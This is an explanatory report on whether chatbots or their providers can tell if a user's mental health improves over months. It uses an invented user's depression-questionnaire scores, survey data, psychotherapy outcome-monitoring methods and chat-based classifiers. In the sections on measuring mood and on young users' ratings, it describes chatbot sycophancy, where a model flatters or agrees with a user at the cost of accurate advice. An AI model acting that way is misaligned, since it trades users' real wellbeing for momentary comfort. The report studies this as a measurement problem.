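# Can a language model tell whether its conversations with a user are leading to better or worse outcomes over time?

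## What it would mean to track a user's outcomes

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to what it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and some people return to the same chatbot for months with worries about their health, work or relationships. Tracking a user's outcomes means estimating whether the user's life or health is getting better or worse over that time. An outcome is how things go for the person, which can differ a good deal from how pleasant or useful any one conversation felt.

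Take an invented user, Hanna, who talks to a general-purpose chatbot several evenings a week for five months. Once a month she also fills in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, for her doctor. The form lists nine symptoms, among them low mood, poor sleep and thoughts of suicide, and Hanna marks how often each has troubled her over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total can run from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual cutoff at which a doctor looks further into possible depression. She never mentions the form in her chats, so the chatbot has no access to these scores:

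| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna's PHQ-9 score | 8 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Severity band | mild | moderate | moderate | moderate | mild |

### How many people use chatbots for emotional support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary with the wording of the question and with who answers it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 US adults that February, found that 10% used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five got emotional support from them, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Elon University Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from May of that year, found a share of 27%, but it counted only adults who use the internet and combined "social, emotional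 and personal purposes". In Britain, Enock and Margetts's *Large Language Models in the UK* reports that 31% of regular users turn to language models for personal and emotional support, a category that includes help with decisions.

Estimates in the research literature vary even more. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which they range from 3% to 70% of AI users, with the reviewers' own approximation at 27%. Some of these studies sampled students and others sampled people with a past or present mental health condition, so the figures are hardly comparable. Pew's 10% is the safer estimate for adults in general.

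Use is heavier among the young. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21. Of these, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, which corresponds to about 8 million people. A year earlier, the same team had found 13.1%, using slightly different wording. Among those who had asked for advice, more than two in five did so at least monthly, and 63.3% had told nobody. No parent, friend or doctor of someone in that last group can connect the chats with how the young person is doing, so the chatbot or the company behind it may have to be the one to notice a decline that involves the chatbot.

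Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) found that 36% of US adults thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for depression, 17% thought they do more to help, and 33% were not sure. The respondents were giving opinions about other people, and none of them had followed a user over time.

### State, trend and cause

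One can ask how Hanna is now (her state), whether she is changing and how fast (her trend), and whether the chatbot contributed to the change (the cause). These questions are easy to confuse, and answering one correctly does not answer the next.

Suppose a system reads Hanna's chats and correctly scores her at 11 in the second month and 12 in the fourth. The scores are one point apart and in the same severity band, but she is getting worse in the second month and recovering in the fourth. Even an accurate score for one month cannot show whether she is getting better or worse, because that depends on how she was doing in the neighbouring months.

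The trend also depends on the period measured. Hanna's score rises by five points from the first month to the third, then falls by four points from the third to the fifth, for a net rise of one. A straight line fitted to all five scores climbs by only 0.3 points a month, which hides both the rise and the fall. A provider that surveyed its users only at the start and end would record Hanna as more or less unchanged. Psychotherapy researchers also check for reliable change, meaning a difference too large for the questionnaire's own measurement error to explain.

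Even the full row of scores doesn't show what caused the changes. That requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the chatbot, or with a different one. Suppose Hanna was going through a separation and had nobody to talk to at night, so that without the chatbot her scores would have been 8, 13, 17, 15 and 11. Then the chatbot helped her in every month after the first, including the months in which she got worse. Suppose instead that she would have called her sister on those evenings, and her scores would have been 8, 9, 9, 8 and 7. Then the chatbot harmed her, and was still harming her while her scores came down. Her actual scores are the same in both cases. Similarly, someone who knew for certain that the chatbot had taken two points off her score this month would still not know whether her scores were rising or falling.

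The same gap appears in real data. Alex Russell, Jon-Patrick Allem and colleagues surveyed 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24 and found that 34% had at some time used a chatbot for mental health support, 27% within the past month. The recent users were more than twice as likely as the others to have clinically significant symptoms of depression, as HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports. Chatbots might make people depressed, but it could equally be that people who are already depressed look for help and find a chatbot available at any hour. A Polish account of the survey, Geekweek's *Depresja, lęk i rozmowy z chatbotem. Naukowcy odkryli niepokojącą zależność*, notes that the researchers questioned everyone at a single time and so could not separate cause from effect. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked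 to a doctor about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having asked a chatbot for advice, after adjustment for age, sex and other characteristics, which fits the second explanation but does not prove it.

The standard remedy is a randomised trial. Researchers randomly assign participants, e.g., half to use a chatbot and half to go without, so that at the start the two groups differ only by chance. If the groups' outcomes later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment is the likely reason. A trial estimates the average effect in a group, but it can't show how Hanna's own five months would have gone otherwise, since she can't live them twice. It also measures only the difference between the conditions it compares. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) summarises a trial that the MIT Media Lab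 ran with nearly 1,000 people over four weeks. Everybody used ChatGPT, and the researchers randomly assigned how they used it (by text or voice, on personal or impersonal subjects). Such a design can show that one way of using a chatbot is better than another, but not whether people would have done better without one.

### Who or what could do the tracking

The obvious candidate for tracking Hanna's outcomes is the model she is talking to. Each time she sends a message, software assembles a text and passes it to the model. This text normally opens with a system prompt, which Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes as the overarching instructions that come before any conversation. Next may come some stored notes about Hanna, and then the conversation so far, including her latest message. The model produces its reply from this text and what it learned in training. Chatting with Hanna does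 not ordinarily change the model, so what she wrote last month can affect tonight's reply only if some of it is in the text.

That seriously limits the assistant's ability to track trends. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges the problem for the most dangerous cases, where one chat may contain faint signs of harmful intent and a later request may look benign to a model that lacks the earlier chat. Hanna's case is milder but arguably harder, because there may be no single alarming message to carry over. The assistant does have an advantage over systems that only read, because it can ask her questions. It could technically go through the nine questions of the PHQ-9 with her, but she might not want that or might not answer frankly.

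A second kind of tracker is a classifier that runs alongside the chat. A classifier is a model that sorts its input into categories, as an email filter separates spam from other messages. It outputs a label or a score, and the user never converses with it. Anthropic runs a small one on Claude.ai that scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fictional scenarios. When it flags a conversation, a banner points the user to a helpline or a trained professional. Each flag reflects a single moment. To detect a trend, someone would have to keep the classifier's scores for the same person over weeks and compare them, and the scores would have to be fine enough to distinguish an 11 from a 13. A label that only separates crisis from no crisis would be "no crisis" for Hanna in all five months.

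Classifiers that detect rare states can also produce mostly false flags, even when their error rates are low. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among a million users, 1,500 would be in the first group. A hypothetical classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so about seven in eight flags would be false. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and that at such low rates small differences in measurement can noticeably change the reported figures.

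The third possibility is that the provider analyses many users at once. This often relies on classifiers too, but the purpose is to find patterns across people, and nobody needs to act on any one chat. OpenAI did this in its part of the joint work with the MIT Media Lab. Automated classifiers labelled nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The researchers kept only the labels, not the text, and compared them with surveys in which users reported how they felt about ChatGPT. Unlike the assistant, the provider can compare thousands of people who resemble Hanna, check what happened after a new model came out, or run a trial.

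But a provider that looks at platform-wide averages can also miss a user like Hanna. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab found that emotionally expressive use was concentrated in a small group, even among heavy users of the voice feature, and they warn that such averages may hide its effects. If one user in a hundred got worse by five PHQ-9 points and the other ninety-nine stayed the same, the average would move by 0.05 points, too little for a survey of ordinary size to detect. Unless the provider asks users to fill in a questionnaire, it has no more access to Hanna's actual scores than the assistant has. For most conversations, it has no record of how the person fared afterwards.

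### What "better" could mean

So far the PHQ-9 has stood in for how Hanna is doing. It is one choice among several.

The easiest outcome to measure is momentary mood, meaning how Hanna feels as she closes the app. The conversation often contains some evidence of it, such as thanks or a change of tone, and a provider can collect more with a rating button. It is also the outcome a chatbot can most easily improve without doing any good, because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. If Hanna writes that all her colleagues are against her, a reply that agrees may well make her feel better that evening but leave her in a worse position the next morning. Among the young users whom McBain and colleagues surveyed, 91.7% rated the chatbot's advice as somewhat or very helpful, but the researchers caution that this may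 reflect flattery more than the quality of the advice. They did not measure what happened to the people who followed it.

Engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product, is an even weaker guide, although companies have it for every user without asking. If Hanna writes twice as many messages in the third month as in the first, the chatbot may be helping her, or she may be sleeping badly and have no one else to talk to at night. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed chatbot users from one survey to a later one. People who interacted more intensively at the first survey had higher odds of still using the chatbot at the second (odds ratio 1.97), while use for companionship made no detectable difference to whether people stayed (odds ratio 0.98). The study links sustained companionship use to lower well-being, but a company looking only at who came back would not have identified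 those users.

Life satisfaction, a person's judgment of her life as a whole, is a slower and broader measure. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising language models for their users' well-being, proposes opt-in follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation, because satisfaction with a single session doesn't provide enough information. For studies, it recommends existing questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which covers positive emotion, absorption in what one does, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. It also proposes measuring outcomes specific to the user's decision. If Hanna had asked whether to change jobs, for example, we would want to know how the job turned out.

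PHQ-9 symptom scores are a narrower measure, but doctors already use them and broadly agree on what they mean. Daily functioning is separate from the score. The form has a tenth question, after the nine on symptoms, about how difficult these problems have made everyday life, but the answer isn't added to the total. Two people can therefore both score 12 even if one gets to work every day and the other stays in bed.

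A user's outcomes also include ties with other people. *Living with AI Companions* links companionship with a chatbot to lower well-being through reduced interaction with humans. That interaction is worth measuring directly because it may change before mood or symptoms do. Independence of judgment, meaning whether Hanna still weighs evidence and makes her own decisions, is harder to measure. Researchers are concerned with it when they rate a conversation's disempowerment potential, which is its capacity to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

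Last comes Hanna's own later verdict: whether, a year on, she is glad of those five months. It has an authority that the other measures lack, as it is her life. It also arrives too late to be of use in the third month, and if the chatbot has changed how she thinks about herself, it may have changed the standard by which she judges. Such verdicts differ by area of life, too. When Pew Research Center asked US adults about chatbots' effects on themselves, 30% answered that chatbots help their productivity and 5% that they hurt it. For happiness the figures were 8% and 5%, and for relationships 6% and 7%. (About half of the adults surveyed do not use chatbots at all.)

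Which measure a tracker follows matters because these measures do not always move together. In the MIT Media Lab's trial, personal conversations were associated with more loneliness than impersonal ones but, at moderate levels of use, with less emotional dependence. Emotional dependence here means needing the chatbot for comfort or functioning so much that it crowds out other sources. Which group did better depends on how one weighs loneliness against dependence.

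The same can happen within one person. Suppose that between the third month and the fifth, Hanna's PHQ-9 score improves from 13 to 9, but her evenings with friends fall from four a month to one. She is better off overall only if each lost evening matters less than one and a third points on the PHQ-9. More data would establish both changes more precisely, and it might show that isolation tends to bring the symptoms back later, which would be a good reason to weight it heavily. But it would not determine how much company is worth to Hanna for its own sake, which is a value judgment that people can reasonably make differently.

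The choice also depends on the time span considered. Hanna may have been leaving a partner who treated her badly during the months when her symptom score rose from 8 to 13, and she may later regard leaving as the best decision she made that year. A tracker that scored chatbots on how quickly symptoms fell would penalize one that had supported her in leaving.

One answer is to let the user decide what to track. This respects her, and it is probably right for much of the middle range, where Hanna's scores lie. But a person who has come to rely on a chatbot may choose a measure that makes the reliance look harmless. There is much less to argue about at the severe end, since few people would say that a user who has begun to plan suicide is better off because she enjoys the conversations. For cases in between, somebody has to choose the measure, and a provider that never considers the question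 still makes a choice in practice. If it compares its models by user ratings and return visits, it is tracking momentary mood and engagement.

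## How psychotherapy measures whether a patient is improving

Psychotherapy researchers have spent decades studying how to tell whether an individual patient is getting better, and their methods are the best available standard for judging a chatbot that tries to do the same. They normally choose a standard questionnaire at the start, give it to the patient, and repeat it later. They must then decide how large a change in the score must be to be believed, and what the therapist should do if the scores get worse.

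### Separating real change from measurement error

Hanna's PHQ-9 score rose from 8 to 13 between the first month and the third. Some of that rise may be noise, because people's answers to a questionnaire vary even when their condition hasn't changed. Hanna may have slept badly the night before she filled in the third form, or read "several days" more loosely than before.

*Clinical Significance* (Jacobson and Truax, 1991) describes the usual way to account for measurement error, the reliable change index. It compares a patient's change in score with the changes that measurement error alone would produce. The calculation uses the questionnaire's standard deviation (SD) and its reliability. The SD measures how widely scores spread in a reference group. Reliability is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variance (the SD squared) that comes from real differences between people. Researchers often estimate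 reliability by giving the same people the questionnaire twice and checking how closely the two sets of scores agree.

If the reliability is 0.84, the remaining 16% of the variance is error. Taking the square root gives the typical error in a single score:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

A change is the difference between two scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the typical error in a difference is larger by a factor of √2:

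standard error of a difference = √2 × standard error of measurement

If a patient had not changed, about 95% of such differences would lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Jacobson and Truax therefore call a change reliable only if it is larger than 1.96 times the standard error of a difference.

Suppose the SD in Hanna's reference group is 6 and the reliability is 0.84, the figure that *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* uses for the PHQ-9. The standard error of measurement is then 6 × √0.16 = 2.4 points, the standard error of a difference is 3.4 points, and the threshold is 6.7 points. Hanna's five-point rise is below that threshold. Measurement error alone would produce a difference of five points or more, up or down, about one time in seven.

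Yet a five-point rise matters if it is real. *LONGCOUNSEL-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) treats five points as the smallest clinically meaningful change, and the rise also takes Hanna across the cutoff of 10. A doctor who saw both forms would have good reason to ask her what was going on, but could not rule out that her condition was unchanged. Her later fall from 13 to 9 is smaller still, so by the standard of reliable change she neither worsened nor improved at any point in the five months.

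The result depends on the reference group. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* used the same reliability but its own participants' SD, which was 4. The PHQ-8 scores in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which derive from real longitudinal data, have an SD of about 5.1.

| SD | Source of the SD | Smallest reliable change | Is Hanna's five-point rise reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|
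| 4 | Participants in the web-based screening trial | 4.4 | Yes |
| 5.1 | Scores in Li and colleagues' benchmark | 5.7 | No |
| 6 | Assumed for the example | 6.7 | No |

The lowest threshold is probably too lenient. When a study's participants have similar scores, the SD is small but each person's answers are just as noisy, so the reliability within that group should be lower. The screening study combined its own small SD with a reliability from the PHQ-9's original validation study, which can make the questionnaire look more precise than it is.

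Measuring more often reduces the error. Suppose Hanna had filled in four forms in each of the two months, and her scores averaged 8 in the first month and 13 in the second. If the errors were independent, the standard error of measurement would halve and the threshold would drop to 3.3 points, so her 5-point rise would be reliable. In practice the error would fall by less than half, because each form covers the past two weeks and one bad week would affect more than one form. *The Duration-Adjusted Reliable Change Index* extends the method to changes that last for different lengths of time.

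A language model that estimates the score from conversation adds its own errors to those of the questionnaire. The 5% false positive rate that Jacobson and Truax accept would also misclassify many users of a popular chatbot. Among a million users whose condition had not changed, about 25,000 would appear to have reliably worsened, and about 25,000 to have reliably improved.

### When a patient counts as recovered

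A patient can improve reliably and still be very ill. Jacobson and Truax therefore also require the patient's final score to fall on the healthy side of a cutoff. They consider three cutoffs: two standard deviations better than the average patient, two standard deviations worse than the average healthy person, or halfway between the two averages (if both groups have the same standard deviation).

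In their made-up example, higher scores are better, patients average 40, healthy people average 60, and the standard deviation is 7.5 in both groups. The three cutoffs are then 55, 45 and 50. A patient who goes from 32.5 to 47.5 has certainly changed, since the gain is 3.16 times the standard error of the difference between two scores. But she counts as recovered only under the cutoff of 45.

Jacobson and Truax generally prefer the halfway point when the two groups overlap, but it works only if the healthy group is actually healthy. The norms for one marital satisfaction questionnaire came from married people in general, including unhappy ones, which lowered the halfway point to about 97. Jacobson and Truax chose the stricter cutoff of 105 for their own marital therapy data. A chatbot provider that used its own users as the norm could make a similar mistake, because people who confide in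 a chatbot may be more distressed than the general population.

England's public health service applies these ideas nationally in NHS Talking Therapies, its programme for anxiety and depression. NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2024) classes a patient who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 as a clinical case and treats a change of 6 points or more as reliable. Patients also fill in an anxiety questionnaire, by default the GAD-7, where the figures are 8 and 4. A patient counts as recovered if she was a case at the start of treatment and is not one at the end. By this definition, 50.1% of eligible referrals recovered in July 2025, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Final July 2025*.

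NHS England also publishes a rate of reliable improvement, which is consistently higher than the recovery rate because it includes people who got much better but still score in the clinical range. The rate of reliable recovery is the lowest of the three because it counts only people who both recovered and reliably improved. If Hanna had been in treatment from the third month to the fifth, her fall from 13 to 9 would have met the PHQ-9 condition for recovery but not for reliable improvement. A patient whose score fell from 24 to 14 would have reliably improved without recovering.

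Even a large improvement in a score can be misleading. The NHS manual gives the example of a patient with post-traumatic stress disorder who reports fewer intrusive memories. She may be getting better, or she may be avoiding everything that brings the memories back, in which case the therapist should work on the avoidance. So therapists also look at the answers to individual questions and monitor daily functioning with a separate questionnaire.

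### Measuring at every session

Most therapy services used to collect questionnaires only at the beginning and end of treatment. Many patients left early, so services had no final score for them. These patients tended to have done less well than the others, and NHS England explains that services therefore overestimated their effectiveness. NHS Talking Therapies now measures symptoms at every session, so the last available score can replace a missing final one. It has outcome data for 98.5% of patients who have a course of treatment. A chatbot provider that surveyed only the users who stayed would risk the same overestimate.

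Therapists can also use repeated scores to notice trouble while there is still time to change the treatment. *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System* (Lambert, 2015) describes a system built for this. Before each session, patients spend about five minutes answering the Outcome Questionnaire-45, which covers symptoms, relationships, well-being and functioning at work or at home. Total scores range from 0 to 180, where higher is worse, and a change of at least 14 points is reliable. Software then compares the patient's progress with that of hundreds of similar earlier patients.

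The software compares a patient's symptoms with an expected-recovery curve, which shows the range within which symptoms typically fluctuate during treatment (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024, *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes*). If the symptoms are significantly more severe than expected, it alerts the therapist that the patient is "not on track".

Suppose that patients who start at 80 usually reach about 70 by the fifth session, and that very few are still above 84. A patient who scores 88 at that session would trigger an alert, even though she has worsened by only 8 points and the threshold for reliable change is 14. The alert can come early because the software compares her progress with that of other patients. But the curve doesn't show how she would have done without the therapy, so she may have fallen behind because the therapy is harming her or because of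 something else, such as losing her job.

### How well therapists notice decline

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) tested whether therapists could tell, without seeing clients' questionnaire scores, which clients would get worse. For three weeks, 40 therapists, half of them trainees and half experienced professionals, predicted after each session whether the client would end treatment worse off than at the start. They knew that about 8% of clients could be expected to deteriorate and that the researchers would compare their predictions with a statistical method.

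By Lambert's account, 40 of the 550 clients had deteriorated by the end of treatment. The therapists had predicted deterioration for three clients and were right about one. A trainee made that correct prediction, and the experienced therapists did not identify a single client who deteriorated. The statistical method, which used questionnaire scores from the same period, identified 36 of the 40. (The study's abstract gives slightly different figures: 100% of the deteriorated clients by the end of treatment and 85% by the third session.)

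The comparison somewhat favored the statistical method. The researchers defined deterioration by the same questionnaire that the method used, so its input included earlier values of the score it was predicting. The method probably also raised many false alarms. Lambert puts the share of patients who go off track at 20–40%, depending on the population. If the method had flagged 20% of the 550 clients, it would have issued 110 alerts to find those 36 people, and about two in three alerts would have been false. That error rate may be acceptable when an alert only prompts a therapist to think for a few minutes, but such alerts would be a poor basis for anything more drastic.

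Still, the therapists predicted deterioration for only about 0.5% of clients, even though they knew approximately how often it occurs. They also described nearly 40% of clients as improved when those clients were reporting more symptoms than at the start. *Do we know when our clients get worse* (Hatfield et al., 2009) likewise concluded that clinicians may have difficulty detecting when symptoms worsen. The therapists it surveyed most often said they recognise deterioration by worsening symptoms, which is what therapists seem to miss.

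Lambert suggests several reasons. Therapists rarely receive systematic feedback on their results, and those who work without it tend to overrate themselves. In one survey, 90% placed themselves in the top quarter of their profession and none below the average. They may also need some optimism to do the job. Finally, clients hide negative reactions during sessions, as researchers found when they had clients watch recordings and describe what they had been thinking. This last reason also applies to a chatbot, which reads only what Hanna chooses to write and cannot see her face.

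### Whether feedback helps patients

If therapists overlook decline, giving them their patients' scores should help. This practice is called progress feedback or measurement-based care. Lambert reports a combined analysis of six studies from his own group. Among patients who were not on track, 20.1% deteriorated under usual treatment, compared with 5.5% when therapists received both alerts and clinical support tools. The share with a good outcome rose from 22.3% to 55.5%. Patients already making steady progress gained little. The support tools are a further questionnaire, on matters such as motivation and the relationship with the therapist, and a list of ways the therapist could respond.

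One of Lambert's cases shows how feedback might have such an effect. A student who was about to marry kept asking her therapist's opinion on wedding gowns, and he thought she was doing this to avoid her fears about marriage. Then the system flagged her as not on track, and the follow-up questionnaire showed problems with social support. The therapist realised she was asking him because her parents disapproved of her fiancé and her mother used every conversation about the wedding to raise doubts. He suggested a joint session with the parents.

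Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system, and the wider literature is less encouraging. *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021) combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients. The effect size, d, is the difference in average improvement between the groups with and without feedback, divided by the SD. It was 0.15 for all patients and 0.17 for those not on track. With an SD of 6, an effect of 0.15 is about 0.9 points on the PHQ-9, which is far too small to detect in any one patient but may be worthwhile because feedback is so cheap.

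Feedback also reduced the dropout rate, from 24.5% to 20.9%. It had no significant effect on the number of sessions, and the four studies that followed patients after treatment did not establish a lasting benefit. Deterioration, which alerts are supposed to prevent, occurred in 5.4% of patients without feedback and 4.6% with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. These rates cover all patients, so they do not directly contradict Lambert's figures for those at risk, but they suggest that a large effect in ordinary practice is unlikely.

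The choice of outcome measure accounts for part of the apparent benefit. The effect size was 0.19 in studies that judged success by the same questionnaire the therapist received, but only 0.08 in studies that used a separate one. Patients may learn to give the answers they think their therapist hopes for, or therapists may concentrate on whatever the questionnaire covers. A company testing a tracker for its chatbot should therefore measure users' outcomes with something other than the tracker's score.

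Feedback helps patients who are not on track more when therapists receive more than the raw score. The 2021 analysis found an effect size of 0.04 for these patients when therapists saw only raw scores, 0.12 when they also saw expected-recovery curves, and 0.36 when they had clinical support tools as well. In a 2024 review, de Jong and colleagues warn that alerts without advice on how to respond may demoralise clinicians. They also cite studies of people with severe mood disorders and of inpatients with personality disorders in which feedback had no benefit and may sometimes have done harm.

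According to the same review, up to half of clinicians don't use the feedback in treatment decisions, even during trials, and in one trial a third never opened a report. Some of the results may therefore be weak because clinicians didn't act on the feedback. The evidence supports a modest average benefit, which is probably larger when a patient is doing badly and the therapist has some guidance on what to do next.

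### What a chatbot usually lacks

The questionnaire would be the easiest part to copy. Software can present the PHQ-9 and store the answers, and because the questions stay the same, it can compare a score of 13 one month with an 8 in another. Ordinary conversation doesn't cover the same questions each time. Hanna may describe her sleep in detail one evening and not mention it for the next three weeks, and her silence doesn't mean she is sleeping well.

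A therapy service also measures on a schedule, whereas Hanna decides when to open the app. If she writes mostly on bad nights, her chats will make her seem worse than she is. If she withdraws from everything, including the chatbot, when she is most depressed, the record will leave out her worst periods. The chatbot's provider could send users a monthly questionnaire, but it would need enough replies from people who had lost interest in the product to avoid the bias that the NHS found in its older data.

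The equivalent of a known treatment would be harder to supply. A therapist knows what the treatment is for, when it began and how many sessions the patient has had, and expected-recovery curves are based on earlier patients whose care was broadly comparable. Hanna never began a treatment, uses the same chatbot for recipes and for her separation, and may have the underlying model replaced by the company while she is still using it. It is therefore not obvious which earlier users she should be compared with, or from what date.

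Finally, a patient in therapy has a clinician who is responsible for responding to the scores. NHS England recommends weekly supervision in which therapist and supervisor review them, and more intensive treatment when a patient does not improve. It also warns clinicians against relying on standard risk questions alone, because four in five people who died by suicide while in contact with mental health services had been rated "low risk" at their last contact. It advises making a safety plan with every patient instead. When patients fill in questionnaires online before an appointment, the service must have a way to act on signs of deterioration even if the patient does not turn up. If Hanna's score rose and she then stopped writing to the chatbot, usually nobody would be responsible for finding out why.

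## What one conversation reveals about a person's state

A chatbot that never gives Hanna a questionnaire can judge her state only from her messages. Suppose she writes in the third month: "Third night with no sleep. Cancelled on everyone again, I can't face people." A doctor would recognise poor sleep and might suspect a loss of interest, both of which are on the PHQ-9. A language model can pick up the same hints, but reliably estimating her state from them is much harder.

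### How software turns a transcript into a score

In most systems, software gives a language model the transcript, a fixed question and a list of permitted answers. The question might be whether the user expresses loneliness, with the answers yes, no and unsure, or an item from the PHQ-9, with answers from 0 to 3. The software uses the answer as a label or adds up several answers to get a score. Some researchers instead train a model to output a number directly.

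Researchers then compare the model's output with human readers' judgments of the same transcript, or with a questionnaire the user filled in. Agreement with human readers shows only that the model reads the text as people do. If Hanna hides how bad things are, the model and the readers may agree on the wrong answer, and only a questionnaire she answered frankly would reveal the error. Readers also disagree among themselves. When OpenAI had clinicians judge ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, the clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, and judging the user's state may be no easier.

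The joint work by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used 25 classifiers called EmoClassifiersV1, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. They check for affective cues, which are signs of emotional engagement such as a user seeking support or an assistant using a pet name. Five classifiers check the whole conversation for broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and dependence. The other twenty check for narrower cues, twelve in the user's messages, six in the assistant's, and two in exchanges between them. The software runs a narrow classifier only if a related broad one returns a yes, and otherwise records a no. This saves a lot of computation because most conversations contain little emotion, but it loses any cues in conversations that the broad classifiers miss.

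Each classifier is a written instruction to a language model. For pet names, the model judges whether the assistant's message contains a word such as "honey" or "sweetie" and answers yes, no or unsure, using earlier messages only as context. A conversation counts as positive if any message in it does, so longer conversations are more likely to be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, it would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations with five messages and 39% of those with fifty. Phang and colleagues adjust for this in a separate analysis. For the roughly 3 million conversations from ordinary ChatGPT use, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole.

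Phang and colleagues checked their classifiers against a small set of internal examples, and they treat the results as descriptive statistics about groups of users, not as precise accounts of single conversations. There is some evidence that the labels are related to what users report about themselves. Among about 400 heavy users of the voice feature, those who called ChatGPT a friend in a survey had more conversations with the broad themes. In the four-week trial, participants who reported more loneliness at the start produced more affective cues. But they did not find the same pattern for participants who started with more emotional dependence or problematic use, which are the states a provider would probably most want to detect.

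### Sentiment at the start and end of a conversation

A simpler approach is to check whether a user's language becomes more positive during a conversation. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied it to conversations from April of that year. Anthropic began with about 4.5 million conversations and kept the 131,484 (2.9%) that a classifier labelled affective, meaning that an emotional or psychological need motivated them. It then selected the coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations in which the user sent at least six messages. A small Claude model rated the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

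On average, the last messages were slightly more positive than the first. An average could hide a group of users who spiralled downwards while others improved, so Anthropic also looked at how the changes were spread. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), the changes clustered around zero, no change was the most common result, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

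Some parts of the method are better validated than others. The sentiment model's scores come from standard test sets, none of which contain conversations with a chatbot. It correctly sorted 92.4% of film reviews and 84.1% of shorter texts into positive and negative. On tweets, which it had to sort into three classes, it got 67.6% right, compared with 73.4% for the best system known. Three people also labelled 100 real conversations and agreed with Claude's labels more than 80% of the time, but those labels covered the type of conversation and whether Claude had pushed back, not the sentiment.

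The instructions also require the model to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling expressed. Their example is a person who feels peace when thinking about death, which the model should rate as positive. That is a defensible definition of sentiment, but the same message would alarm a doctor.

Anthropic acknowledges that it measured the language people used in single conversations, not their emotional states, and it does not claim any lasting benefit. The sample contained at most 1.15 conversations per user in any category, so Anthropic could hardly have followed anyone over time. Anthropic also notes that people may describe a problem in their first messages and discuss it in more neutral language later. That alone could produce the measured shift toward more positive language, even if nobody felt better. The six-message minimum also excludes anyone who gave up in frustration after two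 or three.

Even if Hanna does feel better when she closes the app, she may not be getting better over time. Suppose her evening chats typically begin at −0.5 and end at 0 in the first month, then begin at −0.8 and end at −0.2 in the third. The improvement within each conversation has grown from 0.5 to 0.6, so by Anthropic's measure the chats are going better than before. Yet she now starts and ends them in a worse state, and her PHQ-9 score has risen from 8 to 13. The chats may give her real relief that wears off by morning, or the score may rise during each chat just because she says thank you before bed.

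### Estimating a questionnaire score from chats

The best direct evidence on ordinary chats comes from Ash, a chatbot that the company Slingshot AI built for mental health support. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) used data from 3,953 people who had filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. They trained an openly available language model to read a user's first week of chats and output a single PHQ-9 score, then tested it on 422 users not included in the training data.

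The estimates missed the true scores by 3.98 points on average (the mean absolute error). Giving everyone the group's average score would have missed by somewhat more than 5 points, judging by how widely scores varied, so the chats clearly contain information about the scores. The correlation between estimated and actual scores was 0.67, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. At the usual cutoff of 10, the AUC was 0.88, meaning the system had an 88% chance of giving a higher score to a randomly chosen person above the cutoff than to a randomly chosen person below it. Random guessing would give 50%.

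These results are good compared with earlier work on text that people wrote for other purposes. Tieleman and colleagues cite correlations of 0.39 for Facebook posts and 0.29 for text messages. The Facebook model's developers had trained it on White participants, and its correlation was only 0.13 for Black participants. Models that use clinical interviews do about as well as the Ash model or slightly better, with errors of 3.55 to 3.85 points on the PHQ-8 (the same form without the item on self-harm). But many of those models relied more on the interviewer's scripted questions than on the patient's answers.

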